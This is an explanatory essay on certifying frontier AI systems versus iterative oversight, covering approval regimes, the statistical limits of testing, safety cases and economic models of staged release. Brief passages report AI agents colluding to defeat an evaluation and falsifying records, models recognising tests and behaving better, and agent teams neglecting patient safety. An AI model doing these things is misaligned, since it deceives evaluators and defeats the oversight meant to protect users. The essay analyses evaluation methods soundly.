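# Whether to certify AI systems before their risks are known: early certification versus iterative oversight

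## What does it mean to certify an AI system, and what is the alternative?

Certification is a formal statement by an authorized body that a product or system meets stated requirements. An aircraft design needs certification before its maker can sell the aircraft, and a medicine needs something similar. Since 2023, lawmakers, companies and researchers have argued over whether artificial intelligence should need it too. Most of the argument concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable at the time.

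People use the same AI model to write software, summarise research and ask about a rash, and no one, including its makers, can list in advance every way it may hurt someone. Some conclude that an authority should hold a model back until its maker has shown it is safe. Others would let the maker release it in steps, watch it in use, and correct or withdraw it as problems appear.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

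Certification usually involves more parties than the maker and the certifier. The Certification Working Group, an international panel convened partly at the University of Toronto, holds in *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) that the certifier must be independent of whoever it certifies. Standards bodies write the requirements, the certifier checks the product against them, and an accreditor such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service vouches for the certifier. A certificate is only as useful as the standard behind it, and in 2024 the panel found the AI standards unfinished on the main point. Early drafts set out how a company should make decisions about AI but mostly left open what those decisions should achieve.

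The British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) interviewed experts in fields from nuclear safety to bioethics. Its report *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) found that certification is consistently one of the last governance tools to mature, so certifying AI systems early would reverse the usual order.

Companies often seek certificates voluntarily, to win customers. A government can also require a certificate before release, and *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's NTIA, treats that as licensing. This is also commonly called an approval regime, in which the maker may not release a system, or sometimes even train it, until a public authority agrees. *Certified Safe* (2024) is a detailed proposal for such a regime, modeled mainly on the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). An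 aircraft maker submits a design to the FAA, the two work out ground and flight tests, and the FAA checks the results before it lets the firm build and sell that design. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar process for medicines. It requires toxicity studies and then clinical trials on thousands of patients, after which a review team takes six to ten months to decide. Both agencies continue monitoring after approval.

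Under self-certification, the maker declares that its product meets the rules and is held responsible if the declaration is false. In the European Union, the procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements is called a conformity assessment. In some cases the maker carries it out, and in others a notified body does, which is an outside organisation that an EU state has authorised for the task. An audit is an outside examination of a system or company that produces a finding. The finding does not give anyone permission to do anything unless a law or contract gives it that effect.

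Iterative oversight is supervision that continues after an AI system is released, with requirements that change as evidence from its use comes in. It relies on staged release, which starts with a few users or uses and adds more as evidence accumulates, and on post-market monitoring, which means collecting and analysing evidence about a product once people are using it. It also relies on withdrawal power, an authority's legal power to act on that evidence by ordering a released product restricted or taken off the market.

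| | Who decides | On what evidence | When | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | An independent body | Tests and documents, compared with a standard | Before or after release | No certificate; the maker may still sell unless a law requires one |
| Approval regime | A public authority | Experiments on the product, which the authority verifies | Before release, sometimes before training | The maker may not release |
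| Self-certification | The maker | The maker's own tests and records | Before release | Liability or penalties if the declaration proves false |
| Audit | An outside auditor makes the finding; a client or authority acts on it | Records, interviews, tests | At any time | Depends on the law or contract |
| Iterative oversight | The maker and a public authority, repeatedly | Incident reports, data from use, new tests | From the first limited release onward | Correction, restriction or withdrawal |

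Hardly anyone proposes approval for all software with AI in it. NTIA thought that impractical, since AI may end up inside almost every product.

### What "before the risks are known" means

The phrase "before their risks are known" covers at least three situations, and each calls for a different response from a regulator. Solbakk, Bentzen and colleagues distinguished them for medicine in *Back to WHAT?* (2020), an article on whether researchers should deliberately infect volunteers with Covid-19. They call the situation risk when people know both the possible outcomes and their probabilities, strict uncertainty when people know the outcomes but not the probabilities, and ignorance when people know only some of the outcomes.

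A hypothetical AI assistant that answers patients' questions about symptoms and medicines will sometimes get a dose wrong. The company that makes it can ask it 10,000 dosing questions, compare its answers with a pharmacist's, and find, say, 30 errors. That is a risk of 0.3 per cent, provided the test questions resemble the ones patients ask. The risk here is unknown only until someone runs the test, so it is hard to object to a rule that makes the company run it.

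The assistant may also reassure a man in the first hour of a stroke, so that he goes back to bed. Any doctor could name this danger in advance, but nobody could say how often it would happen, because that depends on how frightened people describe their symptoms and what they would have done without the assistant. This is strict uncertainty, and frontier models have produced real cases of it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, sees no settled methods for measuring the danger that humans lose control of AI systems; a good score on a test of a model's intentions may only mean that training taught it to do well on such tests.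 In cases like these, "before the risks are known" means before anyone can defend a numerical estimate of the risk, and that period may last for years.

Some harms go untested because nobody has thought of them. Suppose an AI assistant has stored its user's weight as 90 kilograms. His twelve-year-old borrows the phone, asks how much paracetamol to take, and gets the dose for a 90-kilogram man. *States of Uncertainty, Risk–Benefit Assessment and Early Clinical Research*, a conceptual study of early clinical trials, describes ignorance as potentially an "invisible uncertainty" and adds that it can concern a single detail of something people otherwise understand well, as in this example. In *Inclusive deliberation and scientific expertise*, the science-policy scholar Andy Stirling argues that the techniques of risk assessment, by definition, do not apply under uncertainty and ignorance.

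So a certificate can cover only the harms that someone has listed, and no one can certify that the list is complete. The list can grow. Once a parent reports the paracetamol answer, that harm can be added, and the company can then count cases to measure how often it occurs. Releasing the system is one way to discover such harms. A tester with children might have found this one sooner, and supporters of the two approaches disagree partly about how far imagination and testing can substitute for actual use.

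### One assistant, two approaches

Suppose the assistant's training takes enough computation to fall under an approval scheme like the one in *Certified Safe*, which applies only to models above some large cutoff. The company needs authorisation before training starts. During training, the company and the regulator write the requirements for release and plan experiments to test each one. The regulator might accept one dosing error in a thousand. The assistant makes three, so it fails and goes back for repair. Strokes have no natural acceptable error rate, so doctors write several hundred trial conversations and the regulator chooses a pass mark by judgement. None of these conversations covers the borrowed phone. The assistant passes after, say, fourteen months, and the regulator approves it with conditions on its use and on monitoring afterwards.

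In that time it has neither hurt nor helped any patient. When the paracetamol case turns up, the company knows within a day that it should switch off the memory, but a change to an approved product may itself need approval. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, said in its comments to NTIA that licensing can delay the correction of errors in products already on the market.

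Under iterative oversight, the company runs its own dosing tests, fixes the problems it finds, and opens the assistant to 2,000 patients at a handful of clinics. The clinics compare conversations with medical records and get the first real figures on missed strokes, which trial conversations could not have provided. The pilot will probably also miss the borrowed-phone problem. If that problem leads to a dangerous answer for one user in 10,000, a pilot of 2,000 has less than a one-in-five chance of including a case. When the company expands access to a million people, about a hundred dangerous answers follow unless someone spots the pattern early. That requires parents to report problems, the company to pass the reports on, and an authority to read them, after which the repair takes days.

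This second route raises a moral problem that the first mostly avoids, because patients' use of the system is part of how its risks are discovered. Solbakk and colleagues doubted that volunteers could give informed consent to an infection whose effects nobody could yet describe. Infection is far more serious than a chatbot's advice, but the same problem applies to any user of an AI system, because a company cannot warn users of a danger it has not discovered.

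The second route also assumes that the company can still change its product after release. The maker of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, cannot take back the copies. If the company had published the assistant's weights, switching off the memory would have fixed its own service but not the copies other people were running.

### Two ways to be wrong

An authority that decides under these conditions can release a harmful system or hold back a good one. The standard example of a harmful release is an antibacterial drug that the S.E. Massengill Company put into liquid form in 1937, tested for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and shipped across the United States in 633 crates. *Certified Safe* recounts that the liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison. More than 100 people died while the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover the rest, and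 a year later Congress required makers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The case strongly supports compulsory testing, but it is weaker support for holding a product back over harms nobody can name, because an ordinary toxicity test, which the company never ran, would have detected this one.

Withholding a good system leaves no such record. If the medical assistant would have sent some people to hospital in time, some of them lost their health because of the fourteen months of review, and neither they nor the regulator will ever learn which ones. With the same evidence, stricter requirements make it less likely that a harmful system is released but more likely that a good one is refused. Only better evidence reduces both errors, and it takes time to gather.

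In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that society can control a technology in its early stages but does not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). According to the legal article *Social Control of Technological Risks*, this happens because people and institutions arrange their affairs around the technology, and those with an interest in keeping it resist change. Three years on, the clinics have closed their telephone advice lines, so withdrawing the assistant would leave their patients with nobody to ask.

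An approval regime acts early, when control is easy but little is known about the technology. Iterative oversight tries to keep control easy for longer. Collingridge was closer to the second approach. He favoured reversible decisions, keeping several technical options open, and systems that perform tolerably even when someone has made a mistake. But Genus and Stirling object to reducing his position to monitoring and finding errors, because he also cared about which technologies a society adopts in the first place. He preferred many small units to a few large ones that need specialised and expensive infrastructure. Frontier AI, with hundreds of billions of dollars going into data centres, looks much more like the few large ones.

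The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a newer form of this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain capabilities quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society open to serious harm. This differs from Collingridge's version in two ways. First, waiting is a problem because the technology changes quickly, as well as because it becomes entrenched in society, so by the time evidence about a model arrives, people may have stopped using that model. Second, early rules can themselves become as hard to undo as the technology. When the United Nations' scientific panel on AI presented its *Preliminary Report* in July 2026, it stressed only the danger of delay, saying that governments need evidence to govern AI well but that clear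 evidence may arrive too late to use.

### How the dispute began

Proposals for an "FDA for algorithms" are older than ChatGPT. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, traces them to 2017, and the legal scholar Andrew Tutt used the phrase as the title of an article. The idea entered political debate on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a US Senate subcommittee to set up an agency that would license AI projects "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke those licences. He also wanted specific tests that a model must pass before deployment, such as one for whether it can copy itself, and audits by experts from outside both the company and the agency. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus testified at the same hearing, and *Certified Safe* counts him among the public supporters of approval.

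Markus Anderljung and colleagues then developed the proposal further in *Frontier AI Regulation*, setting out the case for requiring a government licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and possibly to develop one. They pointed out that such permissions are common in air travel, power generation and banking. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licences that would depend on both pre-deployment testing and incident-reporting programmes, so even this early licensing plan included some iterative oversight.

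Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson soon called licensing a recipe for "technological stagnation", and Engine, which speaks for startups, warned NTIA of a "regulatory moat" around the large companies. The Center for Democracy and Technology objected instead that audits before deployment may not capture how a system behaves once people use it in particular settings. Altman has since changed emphasis. Linford (2026), in *Altman sets AI's harm threshold as checking moves outward*, reports that he told Politico in October 2026 that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in exchange for broad access to AI. That does not strictly contradict a licence reserved for the most capable models, but it puts more emphasis on the risk of restricting AI too much than on the risk of allowing harm.

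Several camps have formed since. Supporters of approval want developers to get a public authority's permission before releasing a frontier model or, in some versions, before training one. Opponents of licensing, such as Thierer and Chilson, see requiring permission as the larger danger. Advocates of iterative oversight would allow release in stages, provided someone monitors the system and has the power to withdraw it. The Certification Working Group and others hope for a market in independent certificates, with governments setting the objectives. The AI Now Institute wants companies to bear the burden of proof before release, but worries that an agency created for this purpose would hand out "check-box certification" and fall under the industry's influence.

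The approach adopted in the most US laws is called "trust but verify". Companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) presents California's frontier AI law, SB 53, as a response to the evidence dilemma, because the law is meant to generate the evidence that later rules will need. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

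## What can testing before release show?

Even if the company behind the medical assistant fixes it, asks it 30,000 new dosing questions, and finds no errors, the assistant could still give a great many wrong doses after release.

### What a perfect score proves

Let p be the true failure rate, the share of questions the assistant gets wrong. The assistant passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually solve (1 − p)^n = 0.05 to find the failure rate at which a perfect score would happen one time in twenty. For small p, the answer is almost exactly 3/n. If the true rate were higher, n tests would turn up at least one error more than 95 per cent of the time. So if the assistant passes all n tests, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n.

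For 30,000 tests, 3/n is 1 in 10,000. If people ask the assistant 10 million questions a day, its perfect score is consistent with anywhere from zero to 1,000 wrong answers a day.

| Clean tests in a row | Failure rate still possible | Failures at 10 million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | up to 100,000 a day |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | up to 1,000 a day |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | up to 10 a day |
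| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | up to 1 every 100 days |

These figures assume that the tests find no errors. If they find one, the company needs about 4.7 million tests, rather than 3 million, to show an error rate below 1 in a million. A pharmacist who spent a minute marking each answer would need 50,000 hours to mark 3 million, so the company would probably use another AI model instead. Any error that the second model missed would then be counted as a correct answer.

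A company with enough money and computing power can run more tests, but the calculation also assumes that the test questions are independent random draws from the questions people will really ask. Testing 30,000 rewordings of 100 questions reveals little more than testing the 100 questions. The test questions may also all come from the registered user, when some real questions will come from a person who has borrowed the phone. If one real question in 10,000 comes from someone other than the registered user, and the assistant gets all of those wrong, it gives 1,000 dangerous answers a day. Running 30 billion tests instead of 30,000 would not reveal these errors if every test question came from the registered user.

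Deliberate misuse departs furthest from the assumption, because someone who wants help with a weapon will reword the request until something works rather than ask at random. A failure rate of one in a million is therefore little reassurance if they can search for a wording that causes a failure.

### A certificate with a number in it

The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to keep the risk acceptable, but it sets no numerical limit. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a certificate that would set one. They model it on aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours.

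In the first stage, a public authority sets and publishes the acceptable probability of failure and the range of conditions in which the system must meet it, such as the amount of glare or sensor noise a camera must handle. Engineers cannot calculate the acceptable probability, because it is a decision about how much harm to tolerate. Levy and Perl compare it to a speed limit, which a society sets knowing that some accidents will still happen.

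In the second stage, the developer tests the system against those two settings. For an image-recognition network, the developer takes a photograph that the network correctly identifies as showing a pedestrian and makes many random variations of it within the permitted range. For each variation, the developer records how confident the network was in its best wrong answer. If these scores form a bell curve, or can be rescaled to form one, the curve gives the chance that some variation will push the wrong answer past the point of failure. The developer repeats this for many photographs, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error. The system is certified only if the total is below the authority's limit. The test does not require access to the inside of the network, so an outside body can repeat it and confirm or overturn the result.

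The bell curve lets a developer get around the 3/n rule by estimating how often failures will occur from how close the model came to failing, even if no failure has been seen. This assumes that the curve keeps its shape far beyond any variation the developer has tried. In one check on sentences with random typing errors, where the scores did not form a proper bell curve, the method estimated a model's reliability at 94.44 per cent, when the exact figure was 94.61. That is accurate enough for most purposes, but the error of 0.17 percentage points is more than a million times larger than one in a billion.

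Levy and Perl use the example of a camera system for emergency braking. They adopt the aviation figure of one failure in a billion hours and divide it among glare, scratches on the lens and electrical noise in the sensor, weighting each by how often it occurs. A rare condition can therefore be allowed a higher failure rate than a constant one. If the system fails, the developer can see which condition caused the failure, perhaps glare from a certain angle, and retrain the network on that condition.

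This is a proof of concept, and Levy and Perl leave certifying a deployed system to future work. By their own formula, a developer would need more than two billion billion photographs to bring the margin down to the aviation figure of one in a billion at 99 per cent confidence. The test also starts from photographs that the network already gets right, so it does not count a pedestrian whom the network misses in clear weather. The method is much more plausible for a tolerance of one in a hundred or one in a thousand, which may be enough for a system that sorts documents but not for one that brakes a car.

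The formal guarantee still does not cover general-purpose models. With language models, small random changes to the text often produce scores that do not follow a bell curve, and the guarantee then no longer holds. Testing every possible variation would be exact, but it is infeasible for networks of more than a few thousand neurons. Levy and Perl also cite a finding by Stanovsky and colleagues that trivial changes to a prompt make leading models switch between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5 to 20 per cent of the time.

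Better statistics might overcome these obstacles, but they would not help the authority with the first stage. The authority can list the conditions a braking camera will encounter, but not everything people will ask of a general-purpose model. It could at most certify such a model for one narrow use, such as answering questions about doses of common medicines.

### Why a pass may not carry over

Even a braking certificate lapses if road conditions move outside the tested range, and Levy and Perl would require a new one after any material update. A general-purpose model is used outside its tested conditions much sooner. *Certified Uncertain*, Depp's essay opposing AI licensing, written for the US advocacy group Committee for Justice, points out that no laboratory can list all the ways a hospital, bank or farmer will combine a model with their own data and tools. The fault may lie in the combination.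 If a clinic connects the assistant to its prescribing software, a wrong dose that a patient might have queried becomes a wrong prescription, even though the model is the same one that passed.

A capable AI model might recognise that it is being tested and behave better as a result, unlike a braking camera on a test track. In July 2026, AI agents taking part in an OpenAI evaluation worked together to defeat it, and some falsified parts of the record.

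Recognising a test need not have such dramatic effects. Anthropic looks for signs of this recognition in its models' internal activity. In its audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, introduced in November 2026, it found evidence in 43 per cent of transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and that this was connected to a choice it then made. The figure for an earlier model, Opus 5, was 32 per cent. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026), a critic on the forum LessWrong, objects that the company gives almost no estimate of what this awareness changed. The model may have behaved better than it would in real use, or the same. Until someone measures the difference, nobody knows how far to discount a good result, and more tests of the same kind would not resolve this.

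Companies also increasingly run models in teams, and a model that is safe alone may be much less safe in a team. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same job to a single AI agent and to a team of nine agents running on the same model, in which one agent managed eight programmers. The job was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the single agent and the team each had to sacrifice some safety or some savings.

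With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the team's programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's programs did. With the weaker Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. More capable models did not consistently make worse teams, though. On a second task, writing a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

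So neither testing a single agent nor testing a team on a different task predicts how the team will behave. Srinivasan and colleagues traced most of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each agent kept to its own part of the program, fewer tried out the whole program, and those that noticed patients coming to harm were less likely to fix the cause. Putting one agent in charge of safety and giving the whole team a written safety specification largely closed the gap. The experiments used only Claude models and goals designed to conflict, so the size of the effect with other models or goals is uncertain. The results are still a serious problem for any certificate issued to a model by itself, because the buyer decides how many copies to run and who is responsible for what.

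### How quickly evidence ages

The largest laboratory trial of whether AI helps beginners with dangerous biology illustrates the evidence dilemma, because newer models soon replaced the ones it tested. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters against dangerous requests switched off.

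Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). This was surprising because models of that generation were already beating experts on written biology tests. Beginners had trouble getting correct answers from the models, which often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A regulator who had relied on the written tests alone would have overestimated the danger of beginners using these models.

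The trial also does not show that the models gave no help. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further through the steps, though most of these differences could be due to chance. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

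The trial ran from June to August 2025, mostly with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and its results came out in February 2026. Anthropic alone has since released Opus 4.7, Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as a worst-case estimate and concluded that policy on biological risks has to rest on continuous testing rather than a single judgement about current models.

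Anthropic tests each new model, which addresses part of the problem. In its exercise for Mythos 5.2, teams worked on difficult scientific problems with the model's help, and graders estimated that reproducing their reports without it would take 15 working days. The estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided Mythos 5.2 had not reached its higher threshold for biological danger.

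The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with that decision but has doubts about the method. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Anthropic has not made clear what score would have crossed the threshold, the number that Levy and Perl propose that an authority publish in advance. He also expects a sudden jump at some point, when someone finds a way around the weaknesses that now hold these models back, and is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance."

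His worry is reasonable. In the exercise, the model still exaggerated how original its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered. If those weaknesses are what keep the feasibility scores low, modest progress on them could raise the scores sharply, and the steady rise of earlier scores would not predict the jump. Testing every new model before release might still catch a jump that came from the model itself, but not one that came from a new tool or technique that people applied to a model already in use.

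### From test results to a safety case

Tests are much better at finding faults than at proving that there are none. If an assistant gives a single wrong dose of paracetamol in testing, that proves it has a fault, which the company can repair before a child is given the wrong dose. Depp accepts this and calls testing essential, but he objects to governments turning the result into a permit, because no finite set of tests can show that a model will never misbehave. That limit does not justify releasing a model that has failed a test, and a regulator could refuse such a model without declaring the others safe. It remains an open question whether people would still mistake the permit for a guarantee.

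Depp also observes that tests, studies of a model's inner workings, monitoring and incident reports each provide a different part of the evidence about a system's safety. A safety case combines such evidence into a structured argument that a given system is safe enough for a given use.

The company starts with a claim narrow enough to be proved false, such as that this version of the assistant, used by adult patients of five named clinics, will give a dangerous dose in fewer than 1 in a million answers. The 30,000 clean tests support a limit of only 1 in 10,000, so the company adds a separate program that checks each dose against a table of safe limits and blocks 99 per cent of the dangerous ones. If the assistant and the checking program fail independently, the limit falls to 1 in a million, and the company can support its claim without running 3 million tests.

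The company then does the same for the other hazards on its list, using whatever evidence suits each one. No one has a failure rate for missed strokes, so the company might offer the results of the doctors' trial conversations, together with a rule that any mention of slurred speech or a drooping face puts the patient through to a nurse. It also writes down the argument's assumptions, such as a nurse being on duty at night. A reviewer checks the case for steps that do not follow and assumptions that are false. If a clinic later cuts its night staff, everyone can see which assumption no longer holds.

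A company can argue that its frontier model is incapable of giving serious help with a biological weapon. The trial by Hong and colleagues is evidence of this kind for the models of mid-2025. Once a model is too capable for that argument, the company has to argue that its safeguards will stop people from getting the help. This requires different evidence, such as how long skilled attackers need to get past the safeguards. The same model may need both a strict and a looser version of this argument. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a single model released in two forms with different levels of safeguards, so evidence that the safeguards on one form work cannot simply be reused for the other.

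The dosing argument is weak because it assumes that the assistant and the checking program fail independently. Suppose the assistant works out the dose from the weight in the patient's record, and the checking program uses the same record to look up the safe limit. If a twelve-year-old borrows a 90-kilogram man's phone, both programs use the man's weight, and the check adds no protection. Tests of frontier models can also share a source of error. If a model recognises tests and behaves better in them, that may distort the results of the company's own tests, an outside evaluator's tests and a simulated trial. Three good results would then provide little more evidence than one.

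A safety case also depends on a list of hazards that may be incomplete. The company can support its claim that the list is complete with searches by outside experts and incident reports from similar products, but this will usually be the least certain claim in the document. The company also normally writes the case and wants to release the product, so it has a motive to stop looking for counter-evidence once the argument seems good enough. An independent reviewer can correct for that only with access to the failed tests as well as the successful ones. Even then, there is no accepted formula for combining a failure rate, a set of trial conversations and a partial understanding of a model's inner workings into one probability of harm, so competent reviewers may read the same case and disagree about whether the system is safe enough to release.

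## When is it worth waiting for evidence about a risk?

If reviewers disagree about whether a system is safe enough, an authority can keep it off the market and ask for more evidence. People miss any benefits of the system during the delay, so waiting is worthwhile only if evidence will arrive that could change the decision. Economists who have modelled this choice give conflicting advice, mainly because they make different assumptions about where evidence of harm comes from.

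### When only use reveals the harm

*How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) focuses on the case least favourable to waiting, where harms can be discovered only by releasing the system.

His model has two periods. In each period, full use of the system brings a benefit b. With probability μ the system is harmful, and full use then also does damage d. Because d is larger than b, an authority that knows the system is harmful wants to stop it. The authority multiplies gains in the second period by a discount factor δ, which is below 1.

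In the first period, the authority chooses x, the share of full use that it allows. If the system is harmful, the authority finds out by the end of the period with probability x. If the authority releases the system to everyone, it will therefore learn whether the system is harmful. If it releases the system to only a tenth of users, it has a one in ten chance of discovering a harm, and if it withholds the system, it learns nothing.

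Let b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9. A harmless system then gains 1 in each period of full use, and a harmful one loses 3. An authority that could never learn more about the risk would release the system if the expected damage, μd, was less than the benefit, b, which means if μ was below b/d = 0.25.

An authority that can learn from use and withdraw the system can accept more risk. Full release brings b − μd on average in the first period. In the second, the authority keeps the system only if it has turned out harmless, which has probability 1 − μ. The total is

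(b − μd) + δ(1 − μ)b

and it is positive when μ is below (1 + δ)b/(d + δb) = 1.9/4.9, or about 0.39. At μ = 0.3, for instance, the authority expects to lose 0.2 in the first period and to gain 0.63 in the second. The first period works as an experiment that pays for itself. Since every extra user adds the same chance of finding the harm, partial release is never better than both full release and no release.

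Gans's January 2024 manuscript has a minus sign in the denominator, which would raise the limit to 0.61. That limit is inconsistent with his own payoffs, because at μ = 0.5 full release loses 1 in the first period and recovers only 0.45 in the second.

Now suppose the authority can widen a release but not shrink it, perhaps because the clinics using the medical assistant have closed their telephone advice lines. If the harm comes to light, the share x of users who already have the system are stuck with it. If nothing comes to light, the authority extends the system to everyone. The expected total is

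(x + δ)(b − μd) + δμ(d − b)x(1 − x)

The first term is what the authority would get from the same plan if it learned nothing. The second is the value of learning: with probability μx, the authority discovers a harm and can spare the remaining 1 − x of users a net loss of d − b. This term is zero if the authority releases to nobody, because it learns nothing, or to everybody, because no users remain to be spared. It is largest at x = ½.

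Setting the derivative to zero gives the best share:

x = ½ + (b − μd)/(2δμ(d − b))

With these numbers, full release is best when μ is below about 0.15. At μ = 0.2 the authority should release to 69 per cent of users, and at 0.25 to exactly half. The best share falls to about 41 per cent at μ = 0.29, where the expected total reaches zero, and above that the authority should not release at all. (The manuscript extends partial release to 0.33, but between 0.29 and 0.33 the expected total is negative.)

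At μ = 0.3, a reversible release is worth 0.43 and an irreversible one is not worth making, so the authority should be willing to give up nearly half of one period's full benefit to keep the ability to withdraw. In a commentary for Project Syndicate, Gans (2024) recommends reforms to institutions and infrastructure that would make AI adoption easier to reverse. For the clinics, this might mean keeping the telephone lines staffed for the first year. The maker of an open-weight model has no comparable way to reverse a release.

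### When a test can find the harm first

In Gans's model, release at μ = 0.5 is too risky, whether or not the authority can reverse it. But suppose a free test detects an existing harm with probability λ and never flags a harmless system. The authority can wait one period for the result and release the system if it passes.

Half the time the system is harmless, and releasing it gains 1. With probability 0.5(1 − λ) the system is harmful but the test misses this, and releasing it loses 3. Waiting for the test is worthwhile if 0.5 is greater than 1.5(1 − λ), which means that λ, the share of harmful systems the test catches, must exceed two thirds. If the test also wrongly flagged three in ten harmless systems as harmful, it would have to catch 77 per cent of the harmful ones.

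The two-thirds figure assumes that the authority cannot correct a mistake later. If it could watch the system for one period after the test and then withdraw it, a pass would need to bring the probability of harm below 0.39 instead of 0.25. A weaker test, one that caught 37 per cent of harmful systems, would then be good enough.

The table compares the two sources of evidence. The test in the last row detects two thirds of harmful systems, and its result arrives after the first period whether or not anyone is using the system.

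| Source of evidence | Reversible release | Irreversible release |
|---|---|---|
| None | Release if μ is below 0.25 | Release if μ is below 0.25 |
| Use | Full release below 0.39; none above | Full release below 0.15; partial from 0.15 to 0.29; none above |
| A test | Release now below 0.25; wait for the test from 0.25 to 0.50; none above | Release now below 0.17; wait for the test from 0.17 to 0.50; none above |

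When evidence comes from use and the authority can withdraw the system, the prospect of learning is a reason to release systems that would otherwise look too dangerous. A test gives no such reason, because its result arrives whether or not the system is released. If release is irreversible, the test is a reason to delay even some systems that seem worth releasing on current estimates, those with μ between 0.17 and 0.25. Whether to release or delay a system with given benefits and estimated risk therefore depends on where the evidence will come from and whether anyone can undo the release.

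*Economic Policy*'s summary of the article, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, goes further, concluding that when only real-world use can reveal harms, "the precautionary argument is turned on its head". That conclusion is too strong for irreversible releases. If such a release is being considered and μ is 0.2, an authority that expected to learn nothing would release the system to everyone, while one that expected to learn from use would keep it from 31 per cent of users.

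Gans's assumption that learning rises in proportion to use also matters more than it may seem. Suppose a pilot with 1 per cent of users has a 90 per cent chance of exposing a harm. At μ = 0.5, the pilot causes a loss of about 0.01 and leads to an expected gain of about 0.32 in the second period. It is clearly worth running, although in Gans's model the authority would refuse any release. Small pilots can expose common faults in this way. For example, a few thousand patients would be enough to expose an assistant that got one dose in a hundred wrong. For rare faults, such as the borrowed-phone problem, learning is closer to proportional to use.

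Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study a beta test, which is closer to the pilot and produces evidence with almost no adoption. They find that unregulated companies are unlikely to limit the risks of AI as much as society would want.

### When time brings evidence too

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) presents the best-known economic argument for adopting a new technology slowly. In the model, every sector of an economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses (a "disaster"). If it does, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and the damage they do grows with the technology's capabilities.

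In the paper's numerical example, the probability that a disaster is coming starts at 20 per cent. If one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, and its timing does not depend on how many sectors adopt the technology. Each year without a disaster therefore lowers the probability that one is coming, even if nobody has used the technology. The probability falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster and 3 per cent after 40.

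Since people learn as much by waiting as by using the new technology, and those who wait don't risk being unable to go back, it is best to adopt it gradually, starting with the least dangerous sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output and that half the sectors using the technology cannot go back. If the old technology grows by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent, the last sectors should switch after about 40 years. If the new one grows by 3.8 per cent, they should wait almost 60 years.

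Faster improvement can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly. A technology that improves faster also does more damage if it proves harmful, and when its benefits grow almost as fast as people discount the future, a short delay loses little of their value. This reasoning applies only when the potential damage is large. In sectors where a disaster would destroy less value than the technology produces, faster growth is a reason to adopt it sooner.

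The 40 and 60 years are not forecasts for AI, partly because the example starts with two equally productive technologies, so waiting initially loses no output. In the slower-growing case, the formula implies that the first sectors switch only around year 18. If the new technology began 22 per cent more productive than the old one, the first sectors would switch in about year 2, though the last would still wait until about year 35.

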